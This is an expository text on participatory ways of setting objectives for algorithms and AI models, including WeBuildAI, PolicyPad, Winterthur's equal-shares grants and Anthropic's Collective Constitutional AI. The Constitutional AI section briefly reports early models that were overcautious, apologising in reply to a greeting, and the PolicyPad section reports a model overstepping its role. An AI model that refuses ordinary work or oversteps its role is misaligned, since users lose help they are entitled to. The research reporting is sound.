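Bauer and Haret also built a model in which discussion misleads a group even though everybody is honest. Participants choose between two options, and the better one is the one with more facts in its favour. Each person starts with some of the facts and supports the option that more of those facts favour. In each round, those who disagree with the majority share the facts behind their view, and everyone updates. The majority shares nothing, because it sees no error to correct.

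In their example, five facts favour option A and four favour option B. Three people hold three facts each. Two of the people initially support A, the better option. The third then shares two facts for B, which persuades the other two to switch. The group agrees on B and stops talking before the two former supporters of A have shared any of their reasons.

For very large groups, the result depends on how many facts each person knows at the start. Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 supporting the better option and 40 the worse. If each person starts with an odd number of facts below 40, the majority is right at first, then almost certainly switches to the wrong option and stays there. If each starts with between 40 and 65, the majority is wrong after one round but recovers in the next, because some supporters of the better option hold out and then share what they know. Above about 68, the majority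 is right throughout. Bauer and Haret concede that the range in which discussion fails is perhaps more realistic.

A group whose members know little can do better if the facts for the better option are slightly harder to find, because that option's supporters then start in the minority and are the ones who speak up. A facilitator could get the same benefit by also asking the majority for its reasons, even when hardly anyone disagrees.

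In the model, participants can't reject a false claim or hide a fact for tactical reasons. The model also defines the better option by counting facts, which people can't do when deciding how much cost should matter.

### The Delphi method and when to stop

Organisers can also repeat rounds without holding a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to pool the judgements of experts. The organiser puts the same questions to each participant separately and sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons participants gave. Participants then answer again, and the process repeats. Because the answers are anonymous, a senior or forceful member has less sway. If the summary leaves out the reasons, the method becomes repeated preference elicitation rather than deliberation.

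The choice of summary can matter more than anonymity. In the earlier example, the tenants start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the tenant at 0.8 won't move. If the organiser reports the average and the other two adopt it each time, they will drift to 0.8 as before. If the organiser reports the median, both will settle at 0.5, because one stubborn tenant can't shift the median of three answers.

The median version ends at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so an organiser who waits for agreement will never stop. If the rule is instead to stop when the answers no longer change, the organiser can finish after another round, report that one tenant disagrees and hold a vote.

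Continuing a discussion until everyone agrees gives an advantage to whoever can hold out longest. In Bauer and Haret's three-person example, this rule also ends the discussion too early, because everyone agrees before they have shared all the useful facts. Ending it once people's answers stop changing avoids some of the pressure to agree and allows for lasting disagreement.

But people may have stopped changing their answers because they are tired, or because they were never listening. Wolitzky mentions a version of DeGroot's model in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. If the three tenants ignored anything more than 0.25 away, their answers would be stable from the first round, and nobody would have learned anything. The organiser also needs to check individual answers, because the average stays the same if two people swap answers of 0.2 and 0.8.

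A sensible compromise is to stop when individual participants keep the same answers after seeing new test results and hearing the minority's reasons. Wicked problems have no natural end, so the group should also agree on a date or an event that will reopen the question.

### Keeping disagreement in the text

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to finish a round without pretending that everyone agrees. They are concerned with language models that a country develops for itself, and use Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose and challenge individual provisions of the model's constitution, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide on them. The constitution should have five properties:

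- Iterative: a defined procedure leads from each version to the next, and nobody makes silent edits.
- Modular: people can revise one section without rewriting the others.
- Justifiable: readers can trace every statement to the source or reason behind it.
- Positional: the text makes clear who wrote it and for whom.
- Legitimate: representatives of all the people affected take part, and the drafters genuinely take their views into account.

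The committee would give each provision one of three labels.

| Label | When it applies | What the constitution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion converges and no material objection remains | One agreed text |
| Contested | Good-faith disagreement persists and follows social position | A primary text and at least one minority text, with who proposed each and why |
| Underdetermined | The drafters deliberately leave a matter open, for instance because countries' laws conflict | What they can fix in advance, with the rest left for interpretation or use |

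Anyone who wants a disagreement labelled contested must show that it survives informed discussion, that it belongs to a constituency rather than to scattered individuals, and that it is about values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The lone tenant at 0.8 would fail the second test. Tenants in damp but habitable flats who kept objecting to the "days unusable" criterion might pass all three, but they would fail the third if they were only disputing whether damp causes illness.

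Beltoft and colleagues want the same committee to write both the primary and minority texts, because a separate body might write the minority texts badly. The committee would review contested provisions at fixed intervals and could make a minority text the primary one. Keeping losing positions on record would also let outsiders notice if one group kept losing. The proposal leaves open how a model should act on a contested provision. The model might present the range of views, follow the primary text by default or refer the matter to a person.

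These labels would make a stable disagreement useful in later rounds, but someone needs the power to assign them and to decide which people count as a constituency. Beltoft and colleagues also treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start, so participants couldn't reopen them by ordinary means. They acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes choices that nobody has democratically authorised. They place this kind of citizen input largely on the tokenism rungs of Arnstein's ladder, because the committee would have the authority to decide.

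### What the simulation of a living constitution assumes

Beltoft and colleagues ran an agent-based simulation, in which many simple actors behave according to set probabilities, to see whether hostile citizens could wreck the process. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 of the committee's seats, and a lottery among the citizens fills the rest. In each of 100 rounds, citizens propose 20 new provisions, and some citizens challenge existing ones. The committee can handle 20 items a round.

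Every provision is secretly either harmful or harmless. Honest committee members correctly judge which it is 85% of the time. Ill-intentioned members vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time. A provision passes if at least half the committee supports it, and a run succeeds if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution are harmless.

The researchers varied the share of ill-intentioned citizens and did 30 runs for each share. When these citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded until their share passed 55%. That limit was 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65% with a mixture of both tactics.

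Beltoft and colleagues mainly claim that the constitution stays stable with 50% ill-intentioned citizens if people acting in good faith hold 75% of the committee's seats. They get the 75% by assuming that all 25 developers and about half of the 25 citizen members act in good faith, which gives 37.5 of the 50 seats.

This works because, under the published probabilities, a harmful provision gets the votes of 15% of the 37.5 honest members and 95% of the 12.5 ill-intentioned ones on average. Its total is 17.5 votes, well short of the 25 it needs. If citizens held all 50 seats and half of them were ill-intentioned, harmful provisions would average 27.5 votes and usually pass, so the result depends on the honest developers.

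Beltoft and colleagues found the same when they varied the number of developer seats. When at least 75% of citizens were ill-intentioned and used mixed tactics, the typical constitution was entirely harmless if developers held three-quarters of the seats and entirely harmful if they held a quarter. The researchers accept that adding developer seats reduces citizens' power. The model can include ill-intentioned developers, but the reported experiments include none, so they don't test what happens when developers' interests conflict with the public's. The risk of such a conflict is a main reason for involving the public.

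When 60% of citizens were ill-intentioned and proposed harmful provisions, the median constitution was 98% harmless, but 27% of runs failed. The committee was overloaded even when everyone was honest. Each round's 20 new proposals alone filled its capacity, so by the end 465 items were waiting and only 77% of the harmless proposals had entered the constitution.

Two other assumptions limit what the simulation can show about deliberation. First, each provision has a correct answer, which honest members tend to find, while real disputes over a constitution are often about what counts as harm. Second, members never persuade each other. They vote with the same fixed probabilities in round 100 as in round 1, so the repeated rounds test the voting rule and the queue, but not how discussion changes people's views. The model also has no separate constituencies, so it can't show whether the contested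 label would work as intended.

### AI agents that write their own rules

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) simulated six AI agents, all running on the same language model, in three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool and trading. In some runs the agents deliberated, proposing rules every ten turns and adopting them by majority vote. In others they followed a fixed constitution, a set of rules that a program had evolved beforehand by generating and testing many versions. A third set of runs had no constitution.

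The researchers scored each run on productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum score of about 0.60. In the shared-pool game, the evolved rules scored 0.472 and the rules from deliberation scored 0.376. The evolved rules also scored 0.139 higher on the grid, but in trading neither method did clearly better than having no rules.

The shared-pool game shows where the difference came from. Each agent gets 10 tokens a round and can keep them or put them into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. Under the evolved rules, agents had to contribute everything and spend a token punishing anyone who didn't. Niranjani and colleagues report that none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed punishment, and suggest that groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. But their examples of deliberated rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the claim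 seems to hold only for punishment that agents spend tokens to inflict.

The researchers then changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything and scored 0.477, while deliberation among agents who could see the new multiplier scored 0.536. This supports revising rules as conditions change. It is weaker evidence for deliberation itself, because the researchers didn't rerun the evolutionary search under the new conditions.

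None of this supports a conclusion about people. The agents were copies of one model and lacked the different lives and interests that make human groups disagree. They also didn't represent anyone, unlike simulated personas, which researchers design to answer as particular people would. The researchers defined success before either method began, as 0.5 times the productivity score plus 0.3 times the survival score minus 0.2 times the harm score. The agents could vote on rules for playing the game but not on this formula.

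## Case studies of small groups setting a system's objectives

Researchers have also run this kind of process with real people, in groups small enough for staff to work through the details with each participant. One group decided how to distribute surplus food. Others wrote rules for chatbots, set the terms on which a foundation pays for local arts projects, or drafted a policy on how students may use AI. The groups differed in how much the organisers let them change and in who made the final decision.

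### Turning each person's view into a model

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Grocery shops and canteens call it when they have food that will soon expire. A staff dispatcher picks a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often did what was convenient or chose organisations they had helped recently, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

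The staff wanted an algorithm to reduce this work and spread the food more fairly, but they weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas can end up with less.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how some of the people involved settled this trade-off over a year. Each participant built a computer model of their own view, and the models voted on where each donation should go.

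The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen of them completed all the individual sessions. The people who eat the food arguably had the most at stake, but they did not take part, so none of the 23 models was theirs. Staff of pantries and shelters acted as their proxies, because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for these clients and Lee and colleagues thought the clients knew too little about how the deliveries worked.

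The models used eight factors:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's median income
- its poverty rate
- the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat.

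These criteria came from earlier interviews with donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. The researchers kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The list stayed the same while participants built their models.

In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. It assumed that people score an option by multiplying each factor by a weight, adding up the results and making some random error:

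score = w₁ × factor 1 + w₂ × factor 2 + … + w₈ × factor 8 + error

The program searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely. Procaccia (2026), who co-wrote the study and teaches the method at Harvard, describes a version in which the errors follow a bell curve. The model gives an 84% probability that the person will choose an option that scores one point higher before errors are added, and 50% if the two options score the same. The program can therefore learn from people who are somewhat inconsistent.

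In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They gave points to each factor, tried the rule on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.

In the third session, participants chose between their two models without knowing which was which. A researcher showed each participant every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with their own answer. Ten people chose the model that the program had learned from their comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written.

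### What people changed after seeing their own models

One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing his rule, he decided that size shouldn't matter. He then used the next set of comparisons to check whether he could apply that decision consistently.

The way organisers ask for a person's view can change the view they get, and the two methods produced different objectives for one member of staff. Comparing pairs reminded her of real deliveries, and she paid most attention to practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote a rule, she favoured factors related to fairness, such as income and poverty. She eventually chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

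The director of a shelter and food pantry instead chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers to new comparisons and his learned model predicted 90%. Automatically selecting the more accurate model would have overridden this choice. He believed that policy should start from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

Among the 14 people for whom Lee and colleagues report both figures, the learned models matched 83% of new answers on average, and the written rules matched 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% down to 56%, which is little better than chance. Lee and colleagues warn that many participants had trained the learned model last, so it had the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking.

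The staff learned from the models that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. The volunteers' models varied too, though the staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. One staff member began to question how much weight she gave travel time, and suspected she had mostly been hearing from volunteers who complained.

Most of this revision happened in private sessions with a researcher. The only group discussion was a one-hour workshop with five participants, so the study is better evidence about individual reflection than about deliberation. Each person who finished had at least two chances to revise their own model. But participants first tried the combined algorithm in the last session, and the study ended before they could request changes to it.

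### Counting the models' votes

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. The recipient with the most points in total comes first.

Participants also helped decide how many votes each group should have. All but one of those asked thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors put themselves last or tied for last, because their part in the process ends once the food has left.

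The following invented count applies those weights to a donation that could go to a shelter, a pantry or a youth club. To keep the example short, we assume everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |
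| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Donors | 11 | Youth club | Pantry | Shelter |

The pantry scores 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143. The shelter scores 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111, and the youth club scores 24 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 46, so the pantry comes first. If the system had counted only first choices, the shelter would have beaten the pantry by 46 votes to 43. A Borda count can rank an option that nearly everyone finds acceptable above one that has more first choices.

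It also can't produce a circular result, because it adds up points instead of holding head-to-head votes. But it can end in a tie. If the three tenants with the circular majorities had used it, each of their options would have scored three points.

Another reason Procaccia gives for using the Borda count here is that the models make mistakes about what people want. If two options' true scores are far enough apart, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse their order, but they may do so when the scores are close.

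Members of each group shared its votes equally. Three staff shared 46 votes, or about 15 each, while six donors shared 11, or just under two each. One staff member's model therefore counted about eight times as much as one donor's. Participants had chosen weights like these themselves, but the weights gave nearly half the votes to the staff, whose decisions the algorithm was meant to improve. One volunteer was troubled to see that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the organisation less.

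The system shows the dispatcher the top 12 recipients, with their Borda scores and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Nearly all the participants liked this arrangement because a dispatcher may know things that are missing from the data. One staff member gave the example of an organisation where somebody loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

### What the algorithm did with past donations

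Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. They used the Gini index to measure how evenly the donations were spread. The index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
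| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Largest number of donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas and also shortened the typical trip. This is more impressive than spreading the food evenly, which is easy on its own. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, better than the algorithm's.

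But this was a simulation, so it didn't test whether volunteers would agree to make the deliveries or whether pantries would accept the food. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Dispatchers were choosing by hand among hundreds of organisations, and any reasonable formula using the same eight factors might have done better. To find out, Lee and colleagues would have needed to test a formula written by the staff or researchers alone.

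They planned to deploy the system next. Procaccia's lecture gives results for past donations but none from live use.

Participants could change the weights, and their earlier interviews had shaped the criteria, but the question was always which organisation should receive a given donation. Robertson and Salehi's objection to school rankings applies here too, because a model trained on choices between given options can't represent a participant's rejection of those options. For example, a participant might have wanted 412 Food Rescue to recruit more donors in poor neighbourhoods, and no set of weights could have expressed that.

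### Testing a rule as soon as it is written

Language models follow rules written in ordinary language, and it can be hard to predict how a model will act on them. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes experts who had this difficulty. In early 2024, OpenAI and several outside researchers held 19 workshops over 15 weeks with nine mental health experts, who drafted rules for how a model should respond to people asking about their mental health. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't check whether a rule worked, such as the one they wrote against playing down a user's feelings. One expert pointed out that a rule may sound good but have effects nobody expected.

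The experts also lost a lot of time to wording. Their discussions improved when they had sample conversations to work from. After reading about a user with dark thoughts, one expert said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had.

PolicyPad is a shared document in which a group of experts can test rules for a language model as they write them. The group reads some sample conversations and drafts a rule. The software adds the draft to the model's instructions, and the model answers the same conversations again. Each expert can experiment privately, and saving a new version updates the answers to all the samples. The group can also edit one of the model's answers, and a second model then suggests a rule that would lead to answers more like the edited one.

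Because nobody has to retrain the model, one round of drafting and testing can take minutes. But if a developer later trains a model on the finished text, that model might behave differently from one that was only given the text as an instruction.

Feng and colleagues tried PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group met once for 90 minutes and had 25 minutes to write one part of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes to write another part with a simpler tool. The simpler tool had the same shared document and language model but lacked the built-in sample conversations, the suggested rules and the automatic check against drafting guidelines.

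The groups wrote 40 new rules with PolicyPad (52% of the rules they wrote with it) and 10 with the simpler tool (18%). A rule counted as new if it added something that was not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's published principles or in a set from earlier workshops with legal experts. One legal group wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction the user was in before answering fully. Another wanted it to answer users' questions about what they can do but refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. A mental health group wanted it to warn users early on that the conversation was not confidential.

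New rules are not necessarily better, and experts who rated policies from other groups in their field showed no significant preference for those written with PolicyPad. Novelty was also hard to judge. A language model first filtered out the rules it classified as familiar, and two members of the research team then judged the rest. Before discussing their differences, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

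The experiment also can't show that immediate testing leads to better rules, since both tools allowed it. The evidence for testing comes from observing the sessions, in which experts noticed a model overstepping its role, for example by judging whether a risk was worth taking. They could then write a rule against this and see the next answer change. The experts in OpenAI's workshops had asked for this ability.

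During deliberation, the experts rarely challenged each other, and they accepted every rule the software suggested. One said that even imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas. But with only 25 minutes, a group may also have accepted suggestions it would have rejected after a longer discussion.

The experts could change both the rules and the guidelines for judging drafts of them. Some lawyers questioned the guideline that rules should follow real professional practice, because lawyers' ethical duties don't bind software. Groups also disagreed about whether a model should ever imitate a professional, which is a dispute about what the system is for. However, the groups had been asked only for rules on tone and safety limits, and nobody had been invited as a patient or legal client. A developer would make the final decision on whether to use any of the rules.

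The tool PolicyCraft also organises policy writing around concrete cases, which participants discuss and vote on. Cases make the task easier for people who have never written a policy, but whoever picks the cases influences which rules people think of. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this in their own study, where each task started from five conversations. They suggest that many small groups could work in parallel and a larger assembly could combine their results, because they think public exercises based on voting and written comments miss some of the detail of people's disagreements.

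### Who edits the draft between meetings

Organisers usually have to tidy up what a group has written before it meets again. *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026) describes this step in unusual detail. It covers rules for students using AI rather than an AI system's objective, but the same step arises when a group drafts principles for a model.

Eight graduate students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, met for three workshops of three hours each in spring 2025. All had recently taken the same design course. Two fellow students ran the workshops with no teachers present, so that participants could talk honestly about how they used AI, including when they had broken the rules. One participant reported relying on ChatGPT for 80 to 90% of the work on assignments.

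At the first workshop, each student picked five topics and drafted a rule on each, producing 40 drafts. The research team reduced these to ten. It merged rules that overlapped, reworded vague ones, compared them with published research and checked its understanding of them with the students. At the second workshop, the students turned the ten rules into an illustrated booklet. At the third, they applied the rules to a design task like those in the course and could revise them. The project therefore included one full round of deliberation.

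That edit affected the content. One student had proposed that people use AI only in the later stages of a design, so that the ideas would be their own. The research team noted that AI shows promise for developing early ideas. The final ten rules don't restrict AI to later stages, and one of them gives advice on brainstorming with it. But evidence that AI helps people come up with ideas doesn't address the student's concern about whose ideas they would be. The group might still have rejected the proposal, but the decision was about values, and the students could have made it themselves.

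The students also extended the policy to teachers. University policies mostly regulate what students do, but one of the ten rules says that teachers who expect students to disclose their use of AI should disclose their own. This topic came from a list of 24 that the two student leaders had prepared, partly from their own experience. Participants could add topics, but only one did, asking for examples of acceptable and unacceptable use in each assignment. The list therefore seems to have set most of the agenda, even though fellow students wrote it.

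Kotturi, who taught the course, had final authority over the rules and used them the next time she taught it. Like the residents in Arnstein's Denver case, the students had influence but no formal power.

### Residents who set the criteria and spent the money

A committee of residents in the Swiss city of Winterthur has more control. Since 2021 a cultural foundation has invited residents, drawn by lot, to share out about 400,000 Swiss francs a year among local arts projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the 2025 committee, whose 38 members used an allocation algorithm they had helped to design. The algorithm follows fixed steps and doesn't learn from data, but like the other systems here, it has an objective with weights and criteria. Yang helped design the process and Scheurer works for the foundation, so this is not an independent evaluation.

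In 2024 the committee gave out half the money through an online vote and the other half through group discussion. The most popular projects won funding in the vote, so the groups never discussed them properly. Members were also unsure whether to support what they personally liked or what would be good for the city, so in 2025 the organisers asked for both judgements separately and combined them in one calculation.

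The members first met and agreed on eight goals, such as helping people learn new things, supporting newcomers to the arts and making local history visible. Each member then divided 15 points among the goals. Curiosity and learning received 19% of the points, and tradition and history received 6%.

Members also said what share of the budget should follow the groups' judgements about these goals, with the rest following individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, with a median of 50%, and the committee used an even split. Members could therefore set both the criteria and the weights, but the problem definition was fixed, since their job was to divide a set sum among the projects that applied.

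Thirty-six members attended the decision day in March 2025. In the morning they met in small groups, each of which considered one goal and gave points to the projects that served it best. Everyone joined two groups. In the afternoon, each member divided 20 points among at least three of the 121 projects.

The algorithm turned these points into spending power. It split half the budget equally among the members, which works out at about 5,300 francs each. It split the other half among the goals according to their weights, which gave about 36,000 francs to curiosity and learning and about 11,000 to tradition and history. The calculation then repeated four steps:

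1. For each project, multiply each supporter's remaining money by how strongly they support the project, and add up the results. A supporter can be a member or a goal.
2. Find the projects for which this total covers the cost.
3. Fund the one with the largest total.
4. Charge its supporters in proportion to what they put in.

For example, if a project costs 9,000 francs and has 12,000 francs of support, each supporter pays three-quarters of their share of that support. They then have less to spend on other projects, which stops a majority from winning everything. The calculation ends when the remaining supporters can't afford any more projects.

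Afterwards, each member received a statement showing which projects their money had paid for. A puppet theatre that planned to cycle into neighbourhoods asked for 14,893 francs. It had support from 17 individual members and from the groups, and according to Yang and Scheurer, neither source of support would have been enough on its own.

The committee funded 43 projects. Yang and Scheurer calculated that funding the projects with the most points until the money ran out would have paid for 35 projects counting only individual votes, or 33 counting only the groups' points. They also scored how well each set of projects served the eight goals. The actual set scored 86.0, and the alternatives scored 71.0 and 68.5. Each score is a sum across projects, and the average is about two per project in all three sets. The algorithm's set scored higher because it included more projects, and there is little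 sign that its average project fitted the goals better.

The comparison also assumes that people would have voted the same way under a simpler rule, but several members said the algorithm had affected their choices. One stopped giving points to projects that already had very high group support, and another ignored projects that had no chance. This makes it harder to tell how discussion changed people's minds. Members were more likely to vote for projects that their own groups had supported, even after Yang and Scheurer controlled for the ratings members had given at home before the meeting. Broad support from the other groups had an even larger effect. Some members had presumably been persuaded, while others were using their points where they would count most.

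Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their chances to take part. One felt that the weight of the goals had somewhat overshadowed individual votes.

The residents made the final decision on the grants, within the foundation's budget and its limits on the size of a request. But they chose the formula's weights before seeing how those weights would affect the result. The software let them try a different split between groups and individuals after seeing the result, but any change to the official result would have needed formal agreement. Running the formula on the previous year's applications before anyone fixed the weights would have let the committee test them properly.

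### Whether the results are better, and whether they last

These studies show well how people revise an objective because they record the reasons. For example, one volunteer stopped caring about the size of a pantry after noticing that he had been inconsistent, which an average of everyone's weights would not have shown. However, most of the accounts come from people who chose to take part and from the researchers who ran the sessions.

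It is hard to tell from these studies whether deliberation led to better objectives than another method would have. The researchers compared an algorithm with dispatchers, one drafting tool with another, and one way of counting points with two others. A test of deliberation would need a comparison group of similar people who set the same objective without discussing it, and none of these studies had one. It would also need a measure of success that both groups accepted. Distance is easy to measure, but people who disagree about how much it matters will also disagree about which algorithm did best.

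There is little evidence on how long the results last. The food-rescue models represent the views that 23 participants held when they trained the models, but volunteers leave and new pantries open. Lee and colleagues considered letting people join or update their models at any time. Winterthur draws a new committee each year, so residents can regularly set new goals, but each committee has to learn the job from the beginning. At the university, the rules took effect for the next class, whose members had not written them.

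## Public exercises run with AI developers

AI developers have asked much larger groups for their views, often about a thousand people at a time. That is too many people to go through a draft with individually, as the researchers did in the food-rescue study, so someone has to condense thousands of short answers into a few rules. The public's influence depends heavily on how they do it.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

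In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 people wrote and voted on rules and the researchers then trained a language model on the result. As far as the researchers know, nobody had done this before.

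A survey company recruited a sample that resembled US adults in age, gender, income and location, though its tools didn't let the researchers match for race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without this background had submitted confused statements. This filter probably removed many people who pay little attention to AI but are still affected by it. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023, but many people have heard of a product without ever discussing it with friends or family.

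Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers started the list with 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, to show what a useful statement looked like. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, typically a few dozen votes each.

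The Collective Intelligence Project cut the list to 275 statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, statements that no constitution could put into effect, and statements about the product's capabilities rather than its values. According to Anthropic's post about the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, one of the removed statements was that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. Many people would welcome its removal, but whom a system serves is part of the problem definition, and here the moderators rather than the participants decided it.

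### Counting agreement in both camps

Polis sorts people by how they vote. It plots participants so that those with similar votes sit close together, and then divides the plot into clusters. In this exercise it found two. To choose statements for the constitution, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

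The score runs from 0 to 1. A statement scores 0 if everyone in one group rejects it, however popular it is with the other group. The invented statements below show the effect when group A is twice as large as group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 87% | 87% | 0.76 |
| Second | 95% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 |
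| Third | 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 |

The second statement would win easily in an ordinary vote, but its score is far too low for the constitution. The first and third are equally popular overall, yet only the first qualifies, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off by going down the public's list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This made the two texts easier to compare. They also worried that training might fail on a text very different from the one they knew worked.

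A majority can't carry a statement that the smaller group dislikes, so the process is only partly the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes. But the formula protects only the groups that the clustering finds. Blind people, for example, are few and may vote like everyone else on most statements, so they would be spread across both clusters and couldn't block a statement by themselves. The public constitution does include a principle favoring answers that suit people with disabilities, because people in both clusters supported the idea.

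The formula also drops whatever the two groups disagree about. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, so the trained model got no guidance on the conflict. Beltoft and colleagues' scheme might have kept both and labelled them as contested.

Huang and colleagues found less division than they might have expected, with a median statement score of 0.70, and they suggest that public participation in AI could overcome partisan divides. But short, general statements are easy to agree on. Nearly everyone can support "balanced" information while disagreeing about which views deserve a hearing, and Huang and colleagues concede that people who share a principle may still differ over how to apply it.

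### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements by hand, for instance combining three about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. If hundreds of people had written separately about racism, the constitution would still have contained only one line on it. Anthropic says that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice.

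They also reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

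The odd wording comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle. These picks are used to train another model to score answers, and its scores serve as the reward. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, with everything else the same, including the prompts. Anthropic thinks reusing the prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of them. For example, a principle about disability has little effect if hardly any prompts raise the subject.

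The first versions of both models were annoying. One answered "hey" by apologising for its earlier harmful responses. The training data included so much about harmlessness that the models earned much more reward for being harmless than for being helpful, so the team reduced the weight on that data. Anthropic writes that this weighting mattered much more than it had expected. The weight set how much helpfulness the models would give up for caution. Unlike the tenants in the repair example, the thousand participants had no say in it, and they couldn't mark some principles as more important than others.

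| Measure | Model trained on the public constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social dimensions on which it was the less biased of the two | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

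The ratings are Elo scores, which researchers calculate from people's choices between two models' answers. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just statistically significant, but Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

The bias result, from BBQ, is clearer. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The gap was especially large for disability, which may reflect the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public model was less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic had already released, on only six of the nine dimensions.

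Surprisingly, in a test of political opinions, the public model matched Americans' answers slightly less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial chatbot's answers will tend to differ from the participants' own.

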